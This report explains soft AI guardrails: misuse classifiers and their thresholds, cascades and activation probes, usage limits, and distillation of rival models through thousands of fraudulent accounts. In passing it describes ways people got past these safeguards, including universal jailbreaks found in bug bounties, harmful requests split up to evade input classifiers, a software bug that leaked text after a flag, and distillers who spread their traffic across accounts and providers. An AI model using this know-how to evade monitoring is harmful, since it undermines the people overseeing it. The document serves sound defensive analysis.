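# Soft guardrails for AI systems: misuse detection, usage limits, privacy thresholds and the threats they fail to anticipate

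## What are soft guardrails, and what makes them soft?

Companies that offer AI chatbots and agents put safety measures, called guardrails, around the underlying models. Some guardrails make an action impossible. Many others are soft, meaning that they rely on an estimate, such as a score for how likely a message is to aid a fraud, or on a number somebody chose, such as how many messages an account may send in an hour or how many users a group must contain before an analyst may see statistics about it. Most soft guardrails exist to prevent misuse, which *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", a definition that excludes accidents and incompetence. Privacy settings instead protect users from exposure.

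### The layers a request passes through

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which household cleaning products are dangerous to mix. Nearly everyone who asks this wants to avoid an accident, but a very few might want to cause harm, and they would type the same words.

Checks on the account come before anything the user types. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the company's own defences, which include blocking fraudulent sign-ups. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that also checks identity, so that a person it has banned cannot easily open a new account. The later layers also depend on what a company knows or predicts about an account. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company applies stricter thresholds on some subjects to users it believes to be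 under 18, and it trained Astra, its flagship model, to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. A company can also loosen the layers for users it trusts. Anthropic, for example, vets some users by hand and gives them access to models whose output its classifiers do not restrict.

A usage limit caps the requests, text, money, time or steps that a user, account or agent may consume. Anderljung and Hazell list such limits among the defences against large-scale abuse of image generators. A limit would allow one question about cleaning products but could block ten thousand variations of it in an hour.

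The text then goes to an input classifier, a model that scores how likely the request is to serve a prohibited use. In Clymer and colleagues' design, this classifier runs on every request, rejects harmful ones immediately and logs the incident. Real systems vary more. *Exstill* (2026), a chip-design paper that surveys how the large developers screen their traffic, describes a two-stage system that OpenAI built against biological misuse. A fast classifier picks out conversations by topic, and a slower reasoning model decides whether the user may see the response. A similar screen for toxic chemicals might flag the cleaning question by topic and then allow the answer. According to the same paper, Google DeepMind uses probes, small classifiers that read the numbers its Gemini model computes internally and so need very little extra computation. Separate checks on input and output are now standard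 for the most capable models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

If the request gets past the input classifier, the model may still refuse it, because developers train models to decline harmful requests. People try to get round this training with prompts called jailbreaks. OpenAI tests Astra against jailbreaks with the production classifiers switched off, and notes that this measures only one layer of the defence.

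An output classifier scores the reply. According to *Exstill*, one that Anthropic has used since releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 scores the text piece by piece as it appears on the screen and stops the reply as soon as the score crosses a threshold. In Clymer and colleagues' design, the output classifier assesses the question and answer together, which helps when a harmless-looking question draws out a harmful reply.

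Review continues after the conversation ends. Anthropic summarises individual interactions, then analyses each account's summaries for conduct that looks harmful only in aggregate, such as an automated influence campaign. In a hypothetical scheme described by Clymer and colleagues, a user who keeps sending suspicious requests first loses access temporarily, then receives a warning, then a ban. In the worst cases, a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities.

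A system can respond to a flagged request without blocking it. When a classifier suspects spam or malware, Anthropic can add to the model's standing instructions in the middle of a conversation. Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails software can mask sensitive data in a request or rephrase it, according to company documents quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The model's developer also doesn't build every layer. *Beyond Training* (2026), a catalogue of the controls that providers offer, reports that OpenAI's toolkit for building agents supplies the scaffolding for input, output and tool checks but leaves the rules to the application's developer. Two products that run on the same model can therefore handle the cleaning question quite differently.

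### Two senses of "soft"

The term "soft guardrail" has no agreed definition. NHIMG's *Soft Guardrail*, an entry in a trade glossary, restricts it to probabilistic controls on AI agents and notes that vendors use it differently. Researchers draw similar distinctions under other names. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) contrasts neural guardrails with symbolic ones, and *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, contrasts probabilistic monitoring with deterministic enforcement. This report uses the term for any safety measure that relies on a probabilistic judgement, which can be wrong, or on an adjustable setting, which someone can change. This is broader than the glossary's definition because it includes quotas and privacy settings as well as classifiers.

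In the first sense, a guardrail is soft because its decision depends on a probability. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) describes the usual form, in which the guardrail computes a risk score *S* for a text and lets the text through only if *S* ≤ *τ*, a preset threshold. The score is an estimate and can be wrong. Monitors that watch agents at work also rely on probabilities and can be wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that one such monitor, ProbGuard, cut unsafe behaviour in household-agent tests by about 65%, leaving roughly a third of it, while the agents still completed about 80% of their tasks.

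A quota is soft in the second sense because its setting is a judgement that someone can change. Suppose a service allows 100 messages an hour. The software doesn't have to estimate anything to block the 101st message, and it does so every time. But the figure of 100 is a guess about what abuse looks like. It would block a student who sends 150 messages in an hour the night before an exam, and allow a patient fraudster who sends 20. A privacy threshold, such as a rule that analysts may see only groups of at least 50 users, is soft in the same way. The software applies the rule exactly, but the choice of 50 is a judgement that could be wrong.

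Many guardrails are soft in both senses, because a classifier's score is an estimate and its threshold is a choice. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a platform that lets operators make that choice. Its guard model answers "safe" or "unsafe", and the platform uses the probability behind the answer, so an operator can make the filter stricter or more lenient without retraining it. In OpenAI's rule for teenagers, the estimate instead determines the setting, since a stricter one takes effect when a system predicts that the user is under 18.

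A hard limit is a rule that software outside the model enforces, making an action impossible however it is requested. For example, a booking tool might reject every attempt to cancel a flight that has already flown. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) distinguishes between making violations provably impossible and making them merely unlikely.

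Better engineering can reduce a soft guardrail's errors, but *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that for some policies it cannot eliminate them. The paper considers a language model that can produce any finite string of text. A computable filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one exactly when the policy is decidable, which means that some algorithm can determine, for every text, whether it breaks the rule. A ban on a fixed list of phrases meets this condition. A ban on text that would lead an idealised reader to do harm is undecidable, so every computable filter misjudges infinitely many outputs under it. A filter that lets nothing forbidden through must then block infinitely many permitted texts.

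The proof has less bearing on everyday errors than its title suggests. Real chatbots cap the length of a reply, and Amer and colleagues count outputs of bounded length among the cases where exact enforcement remains possible. They also stress that their result sets no minimum for the average error. The cleaning question is difficult for a more ordinary reason, which is that its words do not show who is asking or why. They advise that a rule forbidding outputs by their meaning or effect should come with a tolerated error rate, for a stated pattern of use and against a stated adversary, and that advice still holds.

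### Counting the errors

Three ratios describe how often a classifier errs. Recall is the share of harmful cases that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. The counts below are for a hypothetical service that receives 100,000 requests a day, 100 of them harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
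|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Recall is 90 out of 100, or 90%, and the false-positive rate is 999 out of 99,900, or 1%. Yet precision is only 90 out of 1,089, about 8%, so a reviewer who opened every flagged conversation would read about twelve to find one that mattered. Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by almost a thousand to one, so even a 1% false-positive rate produces far more false flags than correct ones. If 1,000 of the 100,000 requests were harmful and the classifier stayed the same, it would flag 900 of them along with 990 harmless ones, and precision would rise to about 48%. Precision therefore depends on the traffic as much as on the classifier, and a figure measured on one product does not carry over to another.

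Raising the decision threshold reduces false alarms but also lowers recall. Whether false alarms or missed misuse is worse depends on what a flag triggers. Precision of 8% is workable if a flag only sends the conversation to a second, more careful model, but indefensible if every flag closes an account. False alarms can disrupt legitimate work even when nobody loses an account. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that, before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that the model's safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for cyber misuse and slow, pause or stop the work, including work unrelated to security.

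### How well the safeguards hold

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the broadest independent assessment, draws on more than 100 experts. It rates content filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, though they need extra computing power and remain open to some attacks. Monitoring users lets developers cut off malicious ones, but it can also hinder legitimate safety research, and some misuse is hard to detect. Since no single safeguard is reliable, the report describes combining them in layers, which engineers call defence in depth. This approach assumes that each layer has a fair chance of catching what the others miss.

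Bengio and colleagues report that attacks are succeeding less often, though the rate started high. Their clearest data concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will process, such as a web page. According to developers' figures, the success rate of these attacks within ten attempts fell across major models released between May 2024 and August 2025 but stayed relatively high. OpenAI has since reported that Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, against 96.23% for its predecessor. That would be a large improvement, but OpenAI ran the test itself, used automated attacks from the same programme that it uses in training, and averaged the results over single queries, so the figure can't be treated as a continuation of the earlier series. It also measures the model's own resistance to hijacking rather than how well a classifier detects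 a malicious customer.

Bengio and colleagues regard the shortage of evidence as a problem in itself. Little is known about how well safeguards perform across the real uses of AI systems, and developers differ widely in how much they disclose. The procedures around safeguards can also be unclear. For example, *Beyond Training* found no documented way to appeal a refusal by Anthropic's classifiers.

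### Threat models

Every error rate depends on a list of what counts as an error, and that list comes from a threat model, the written assumptions about who might cause harm, what harm, by what means and through which product. Clymer and colleagues define their threat model unusually exactly. The adversary is a novice with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend, who devotes more than two weeks to attempting large-scale harm along one specified route. Experts write a set of harmful requests to represent that route, and testers try to get answers to them. The argument that the system is safe depends on the explicit premise that the assistant poses no risk of the relevant kind except by helping such novices along that route, so it does not cover well-funded groups or other routes.

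Threat models also differ in which parts of a system they assume an attacker can reach. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, distinguishes an outsider who can only plant material where the agent will find it, a user who can type to the agent directly, and an insider with access to its memory or its model. Designers who build a classifier to score only what users type are assuming that the danger comes from users.

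Companies sometimes foresee a threat before they release a product. When Anthropic tested a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, it concluded that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam, and before launch it built new detection methods and a way to disable the tool for suspect accounts. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such preparation is far from universal. It says that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

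The central claim about soft guardrails is that each one depends on a guess about future threats, even if nobody wrote the guess down. A classifier's makers guess when they choose examples of misuse for training. Whoever sets a quota guesses when choosing the number, and whoever sets a privacy threshold guesses how much detail investigators will ever need. Recall figures depend on a guess too, because someone has to decide which 100 requests in the table count as harmful. If that person hadn't thought of a kind of misuse, requests of that kind would be counted among the 99,900 harmless ones.

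## How does a misuse classifier decide what to flag?

A misuse classifier is usually a language model, or a small add-on to one, trained to produce a score instead of an answer. Among the best-documented examples are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first generation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which scored live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. Anthropic's staff wrote most of the first paper and all of the second, and they designed the tests, although outsiders carried out most of the attacks.

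### From a policy to training examples

Building a misuse classifier starts with a written policy, which Sharma and colleagues call a constitution, that lists forbidden and permitted kinds of content in ordinary language. In their published example, which covers chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring, producing and weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals, and evading the checks that suppliers run on orders. The permitted list is much longer. It covers the chemistry of cooking, batteries and fireworks, and also crimes that have nothing to do with chemistry, such as phishing. These crimes are listed as permitted because this classifier screens only for chemical weapons, so some other safeguard would have to deal with them.

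A classifier needs many thousands of examples, and genuine requests for nerve agents are scarce, so Anthropic generated its own. A "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse, wrote requests for every category in the constitution, then harmful and harmless replies to them. Another model removed any refusals. The researchers then made more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and applying known jailbreak techniques. They also added harmless conversations from outside contractors rather than from customers.

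Adding examples generated from the permitted side of the constitution improved the classifiers' robustness to attacks by over 40%. Sharma and colleagues think this is because the classifier learns from these examples where harmless chemistry ends. If a classifier gives high scores to homework questions, its developers have to raise the threshold to avoid flagging them, and the higher threshold lets more attacks through. Poor examples can also make a classifier worse. For the chemical-weapons version, the team left out a batch of machine-written attacks because the "benign" examples that came with them were too close to the forbidden categories.

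A developer can avoid training a classifier by prompting an ordinary language model with the policy and asking whether a given text violates it. This makes the policy easy to change, but in Sharma and colleagues' tests, prompted classifiers cost more to run, blocked more ordinary requests and stopped fewer attacks than trained ones.

### Scoring the request and the reply

The first generation used two classifiers. The input classifier was a version of Claude that received the whole request in a template with a question about whether the request was harmful, and its answer determined the score. Anthropic also trained it to block attempts to set up a code for communicating with the model, whatever the code's purpose.

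The output classifier's task was harder because it had to judge each reply before the reply was complete. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimated the probability that the complete reply would be harmful. If *p*ₖ is the estimate after *k* tokens and *τ* is the threshold, the system stopped the reply at the first *k* for which *p*ₖ > *τ*. No later estimate could restart the reply, so only the highest estimate so far mattered. To account for this, Anthropic began training by grading the estimate at every token and gradually moved to grading the running maximum.

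A reply can reveal harmful information before the output classifier stops it. To measure how often this happens, Sharma and colleagues took 10,000 replies to attempted jailbreaks, of which the system blocked 96.7%. If the output classifier had blocked a reply, they cut it off where a user would have stopped seeing text and had a language model judge the part the user would have seen. The model rated 117 of these shortened replies as harmful, or 1.17% of all attempts, in addition to the 3.3% of replies that the system had not blocked.

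### Choosing the threshold

A score is only useful once someone decides how high is too high. Decision theory offers a simple rule. Let *p* be the probability that a conversation is harmful, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Flagging the conversation does damage only if it is harmless, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − *p*)*F*. Letting it through does damage only if it is harmful, so the expected cost of that is *pM*. Flagging is the cheaper choice when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to

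*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If missing a harmful request is 99 times as bad as flagging a harmless one, the system should flag anything with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. If a miss is a million times as bad, the threshold falls to about one in a million, and the system should probably block most chemistry questions. Setting the threshold therefore requires an estimate of the harm, which is very uncertain for weapons. The harm depends on whether the reply adds anything to the information available in a library, whether the person would carry out the plan, and whether something else would stop them.

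The harm from a false alarm is easier to estimate. It depends on what the flag triggers, so one classifier can have several thresholds, with a low one for a second look and a much higher one for a ban.

The rule also requires *p* to be a true probability for live traffic, which a raw score usually isn't. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, and it gives a conversation a score of 0.99. In the training mix, the odds that the conversation is harmful are 99 to 1. If only one real conversation in 10,000 is harmful, the odds shrink to 99 to 9,999, and the true probability is about 1%.

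In practice, developers find thresholds by experiment. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most attacks within set limits on false positives. One limit allowed at most an extra 0.5% of false positives on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. Such a limit implies a figure for the harm of a missed attack, even if the company never states one, because the company is deciding how many false positives it will accept to catch one more attack.

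*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind paper, chooses the threshold for a cyber-misuse classifier by minimising a weighted sum of error rates, with a weight of 50 on false alarms in ordinary traffic and 5 on missed attacks. Because the weights apply to rates rather than to single errors, how much one miss counts relative to one false alarm depends on how common attacks are. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a single miss raises the miss rate about 10,000 times as much as a single false alarm raises the false-alarm rate. The weights then treat one miss as being as bad as about 1,000 false alarms.

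An earlier version of the work gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5. With a weight of 1, the probe that the researchers later selected for further study wrongly flagged 0.21% of ordinary requests and missed about 17% of short attacks. With a weight of 5, it wrongly flagged 0.7% and missed about 9%. The researchers raised the weight because they judged, reasonably, that the earlier miss rates were far too high.

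### What attackers found

To test the first generation, Anthropic ran a bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find flaws. It invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took an active part, and challenged them to get the guarded model to answer ten forbidden questions about weapons. The largest prize, $15,000, was for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question in a subject. Anthropic focused on these because a novice trying to build a weapon would need many detailed, correct answers and couldn't tell which ones were wrong. An answer counted as a success if it contained at least half the detail that an unguarded model gave. After an estimated 3,000 or more hours of work, none of the 113 reports contained successful answers to all ten questions.

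The result is impressive, but the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version to detect chemical weapons misuse. It blocked 95% of a set of automated attacks, while the model's own refusals blocked 14%. It also refused an extra 19 of 5,000 sampled real conversations (0.38%) and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Human attackers never tested this version, so the 0.38% refusal rate doesn't apply to the system that faced thousands of hours of attacks.

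The programme also exposed a fault outside the classifiers. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but a software error had been letting through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged the reply.

Later testing found two weaknesses in the design. The input classifier worked best when a harmful request arrived in one piece, and the output classifier scored the reply without the question. Attackers exploited both weaknesses, and Cunningham and colleagues responded with an exchange classifier, which scores the request first and then scores each new part of the reply together with the request.

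A new bounty programme tested the old design and the exchange classifier with eight questions. Any attack that got the model to answer more than five of them counted as a high-risk vulnerability. Attackers found 13 of these in 695,000 queries against the old design and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, so the rate per query fell by about half. However, the exchange classifier cost 50% more to run, because a larger model had to score the replies as well as the requests.

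### Why one classifier is rarely enough

When misuse is rare, a service that relies on a single classifier can flag far more harmless conversations than harmful ones. If a service handles 10 million conversations a day and one in 10,000 is harmful, it has 1,000 harmful conversations a day. A classifier with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would flag 800 of them, along with about 100,000 harmless ones. Its precision would be about 0.8%, so refusing every flagged conversation would block about 125 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

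Now suppose that a second classifier checks only the flagged conversations, with 90% recall and the same 1% false-positive rate.

| | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 800 | about 100,000 | 0.8% |
| After the second stage | 720 | about 1,000 | 42% |

The second stage removes 99% of the false flags and loses only 80 of the true ones. It handles only about 1% of the traffic, so it can be a model that uses far more compute per request. Engineers call this arrangement a cascade. By the threshold rule, the first stage can have a low threshold because a false alarm there only leads to a second check.

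The figures in the table optimistically assume that the two classifiers make independent mistakes. A toxicology student's question that confuses the first classifier may well confuse the second. If the second stage wrongly flagged 20% rather than 1% of the harmless conversations it received, about 20,000 false flags would remain and precision would be roughly 3.5%. Two classifiers that share a weakness will also miss the same attacks. A cascade therefore works best when its stages are different kinds of classifier.

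### Cascades and probes in practice

Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade from two exchange classifiers, the first about a third of the size of the second and using about a third of the compute. The first stage passed about 10% of traffic to the second. Together with a newer model and more efficient software, the cascade cut compute to less than a fifth of what the single exchange classifier had needed. The first stage still accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute because it ran on every conversation, while the second ran on only a tenth of them. To save much more, Anthropic needed a first stage that used almost no compute.

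Activation probes are small classifiers, used by Google DeepMind among others, that read numbers called activations from the layers of the model that is writing the reply. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The score is *σ*(*w* · *a* + *b*), where *a* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant also learned in training, and *σ* maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe covering every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

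Training a probe to work on unfinished replies takes care because two replies might open with the same harmless paragraph before one turns to weapons. Standard training labels the opening as harmful in one case and harmless in the other, which pushes the probe towards a score of 50% for a harmless paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues changed the training to give the most weight to the places where the probe scores highest. Training then barely penalises a low score on the shared opening but heavily penalises a confident false alarm. They also averaged the score over 16 tokens so that one odd word couldn't stop a reply.

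Besides saving money, the probe improved detection. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, its scores agreed less with those of a separate classifier than two separate classifiers agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier therefore caught more attacks than combining two classifiers. In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and passes on about 5.5% of them. The system decides on those using a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the score from a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models (45%).

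| System | Computing cost (first design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is large and convincing. The improvement in refusals is smaller than it appears in the paper's headline comparison, which sets the final system's 0.05% against the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. The two figures come from different policies and different samples of traffic. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and both intermediate designs had lower rates than the final one. The 0.05% comes from a month in which the system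 scored real traffic without acting on it. It counts every flag, correct or not, so it is an upper limit on false alarms rather than a measured false-positive rate. Even that rate would produce 5,000 flags a day on the imaginary service above. With only 1,000 harmful conversations to find, precision could not exceed 20%.

The evidence on robustness is encouraging but thin. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 queries. At the first design's rate, they would have been expected to find between three and four. If such discoveries come at random, attackers would still find one or none about 12% of the time at that rate. The test also changed before the two cascades were tested, with four of the eight questions replaced and the prizes restructured. No participant found a universal jailbreak for either cascade, but experts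 outside the bounty programme found some for the version without a probe, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

Google DeepMind's cascade instead uses a probe with two thresholds. Requests with very low scores pass, those with very high scores are flagged immediately, and only the uncertain cases in between go to a larger model. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything and gave a slightly lower error, although the margins of error overlap. This saves more computation than checking every high score, but the larger model cannot correct the probe's most confident mistakes.

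### OpenAI's biology monitor

OpenAI's two-tier biology monitor is also a cascade. However, its first tier only picks out conversations about biology for the reasoning model to check, whereas Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of an attack. OpenAI used this approach for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks online, and later for GPT-5.

A topic filter helps against disguised requests because an attacker who hides harmful intent may still have to mention biology, and any mention triggers the second tier. However, every biology student's homework also gets the compute-heavy check, so the approach suits a subject that takes up a small share of traffic. It would save much less compute in computer security, where, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* points out, harmful requests closely resemble valuable defensive work and look somewhat like everyday programming.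 That domain has since become pressing for OpenAI as well, whose *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for a "High" level of cyber capability.

Public evidence on how well the biology monitor works is limited. According to *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an outside commentary on OpenAI's report, the monitor scored 84% on one test set, and the model's training prevented bad outputs on 88% and 97% of inputs in two others. The commentary calls these defences moderately robust and warns that sophisticated users may be better at bypassing them than the tests suggest.

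Missing 16% of harmful exchanges may matter less than it sounds. In *Risky Business*, NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports OpenAI's view that making a biological weapon would probably take weeks or months of repeated questions, which gives the company many chances to notice. If the monitor's misses were independent, five harmful exchanges in a row would all escape it only about once in 10,000 attempts. But a universal jailbreak works repeatedly, so the misses would not be independent for an attacker who had one. This is a good reason to measure robustness by searching for universal jailbreaks, as Anthropic does, as well as by the share of single attacks caught.

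### What over-blocking costs

A classifier can refuse few requests overall but many from people who work near the forbidden subject. Sharma and colleagues' chemical-weapons classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of general conversations, but they blocked 3.4% of users' chemistry questions in addition to the 3.6% that the model itself refused. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and 26% of those in GPQA, which has much harder questions written to test expert knowledge. The burden falls mainly on chemists, who have the most legitimate use for detailed answers. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so part of the problem is small models' limited chemistry knowledge.

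Computer security shows the same pattern. Google DeepMind's researchers tested their classifiers on harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain a famous data breach or to check code for weaknesses. Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as a classifier, wrongly flagged 14% of these but only 0.3% of ordinary requests. The probe they selected wrongly flagged 6.7% of the questions resembling attacks. When choosing its threshold, they had given such errors little weight, even less than they gave missed attacks. That choice is defensible if a flag leads to a closer look, but if a flag ends the conversation, these errors deny help to people who defend computer systems.

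Misuse checks also slow the system down for everyone. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* compared commercial filters, open-source classifiers and general-purpose language models on harmful prompts and on harmless prompts that only sound harmful. The paper comes from Enkrypt AI, which sells guardrails and included its own product in the comparison. That product did well, with a perfect score on a set of long attack prompts that the company had assembled itself. The ranking of products therefore deserves little trust, but the comparisons within a single model are more useful. When Gemini 2.0 Flash was asked to reason step by step before judging, rather than follow a simple instruction, its score on one set of jailbreaks rose from 0.78 to 0.90. Its score on harmless but alarming-sounding prompts fell from 0.96 to 0.82, and each of those checks took 1.8 seconds instead of 0.6. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet,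 the step-by-step check took about eight seconds.

Those scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number, so we can't use them to calculate the share of innocent users a product would turn away. Even a better measure of the refusal rate would miss much of the harm from mistaken refusals, because it would count a curious user who simply moves on the same as a poison-control nurse who needs the answer immediately. The threshold rule would assign these two users very different values of *F*.

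## What do usage and resource limits prevent?

Because a usage limit counts consumption without judging what a message means, it can restrain misuse that every classifier misses.

### How providers ration use

A rate limit caps use over a short period, such as a minute, and a quota caps the total over a day or a month. A spending cap stops the service when a customer's bill reaches a set amount. Agents can keep working unattended, so developers also limit how many steps an agent may take and how long it may run. Providers often set these limits by tier, low for new accounts and higher for customers who have a payment history or have verified their identity.

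A common way to enforce a rate limit is the token bucket. (The tokens here are permits to send a request, not pieces of text.) The bucket refills at a steady rate until it is full:

allowance = min(capacity, allowance + refill rate × time)

Suppose each user has a bucket that holds 100 permits, starts full and gains 10 a minute. Each request uses up one permit, and the software refuses requests while the bucket is empty. A user can send 100 requests at once and then 10 a minute, or at most 100 + 10 × 60 = 700 in the first hour. The long-run limit is 600 an hour, or 14,400 a day. The rule suits people who work in bursts. A cruder scheme that resets a quota of 600 requests every hour would let someone send 600 just before a reset and another 600 just after it.

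Providers often set usage limits for commercial reasons. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reports that people used OpenClaw, a tool that runs agents continuously, on flat $20-a-month Claude subscriptions. Heavy users strained the supply of computing power, and Anthropic introduced five-hour session caps at peak times and pushed developers towards metered billing. A limit chosen to share out computing power has no particular connection to how much use would be dangerous. Enforcement can also go wrong. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses* reports that Anthropic's abuse filters banned some users by mistake when the company tightened its checks against outside software posing as its own coding tool.

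### Limits against repeated attempts

Limits are most useful against an abuser who will probably fail on any one attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.001, an abuser has a 9.5% chance of succeeding under a cap of 100 attempts and a 63% chance under a cap of 1,000. Lowering the cap from 1,000 to 100 is clearly worthwhile, but an abuser with ten accounts still gets 1,000 attempts. Limiting the chance to 1% would require a cap of about ten attempts, which is far too low for a general limit on paying customers.

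Real attempts to get past a safeguard are rarely independent. Later attempts are no more likely to succeed than the first if the safeguard blocks a subject however the user words the request, but they are more likely to succeed if the attacker learns from refusals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an AI lab trying to extract Claude's private reasoning, which sent over 12,000 trial requests, each using a different technique. Claude rejected the vast majority, but the lab then reused the successful techniques in a larger campaign. By then its chance of success per request was no longer small, so a usage cap could only limit how much reasoning the lab extracted.

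A usage limit protects people only if the harm requires heavy use, accounts are hard to get, and the limit applies to the quantity that determines the harm.

### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Some companies also distil a rival's model, against the rival's terms of service, by collecting its answers through false accounts. This requires a very large number of answers, so it should be the kind of misuse that usage limits prevent best.

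In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, fewer than the example bucket would allow in an hour. Anthropic gave more detail in September, after identifying campaigns by seven Chinese labs. The table averages the reported traffic across the accounts.

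| Company | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Peak day | nearly 3 million | more than 3,500 | about 860 |
| Zhipu | 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | about 280 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | more than 400,000 | more than 1,500 | about 13 |
| Moonshot | 10 days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 6 |

Some accounts were busier than these averages, and the rows cover only part of some campaigns. Alibaba's exchanges totalled over 151 million between May and July. But even on its busiest day, Alibaba's average was only about 6% of what the example bucket would permit, and the Xiaomi and Moonshot accounts were no busier on average than an ordinary person using a chatbot. A cap low enough to stop them would make the service useless to most customers.

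Anthropic itself counted this traffic and attributed it to the companies, and it has a commercial interest in the accusation. Others describe the same pattern. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes a February letter to a US House committee in which OpenAI says that Chinese firms get round its access restrictions through third-party routers and rely on networks of unauthorised resellers. The article also notes that many people accuse the American developers of training on other people's data without permission. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names six firms and says that they drew on Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, deliberately spreading their requests over several providers. Its totals are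 rough (billions of tokens across millions of exchanges), so it supports Anthropic's description of the method more than the figures in the table.

### The price of an account

Usage limits failed against these campaigns largely because new accounts were easy to obtain. Proxy services open accounts in bulk with false identities and stolen payment cards, then resell access. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

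A rough formula shows what a provider can do about this. Suppose a distiller wants *V* exchanges a day, the provider allows *L* a day per account, an account costs *c* to set up, and the provider bans it after *T* days. The distiller needs *V*/*L* accounts at a time and must replace them every *T* days, so accounts cost it

*cV* / (*LT*) a day.

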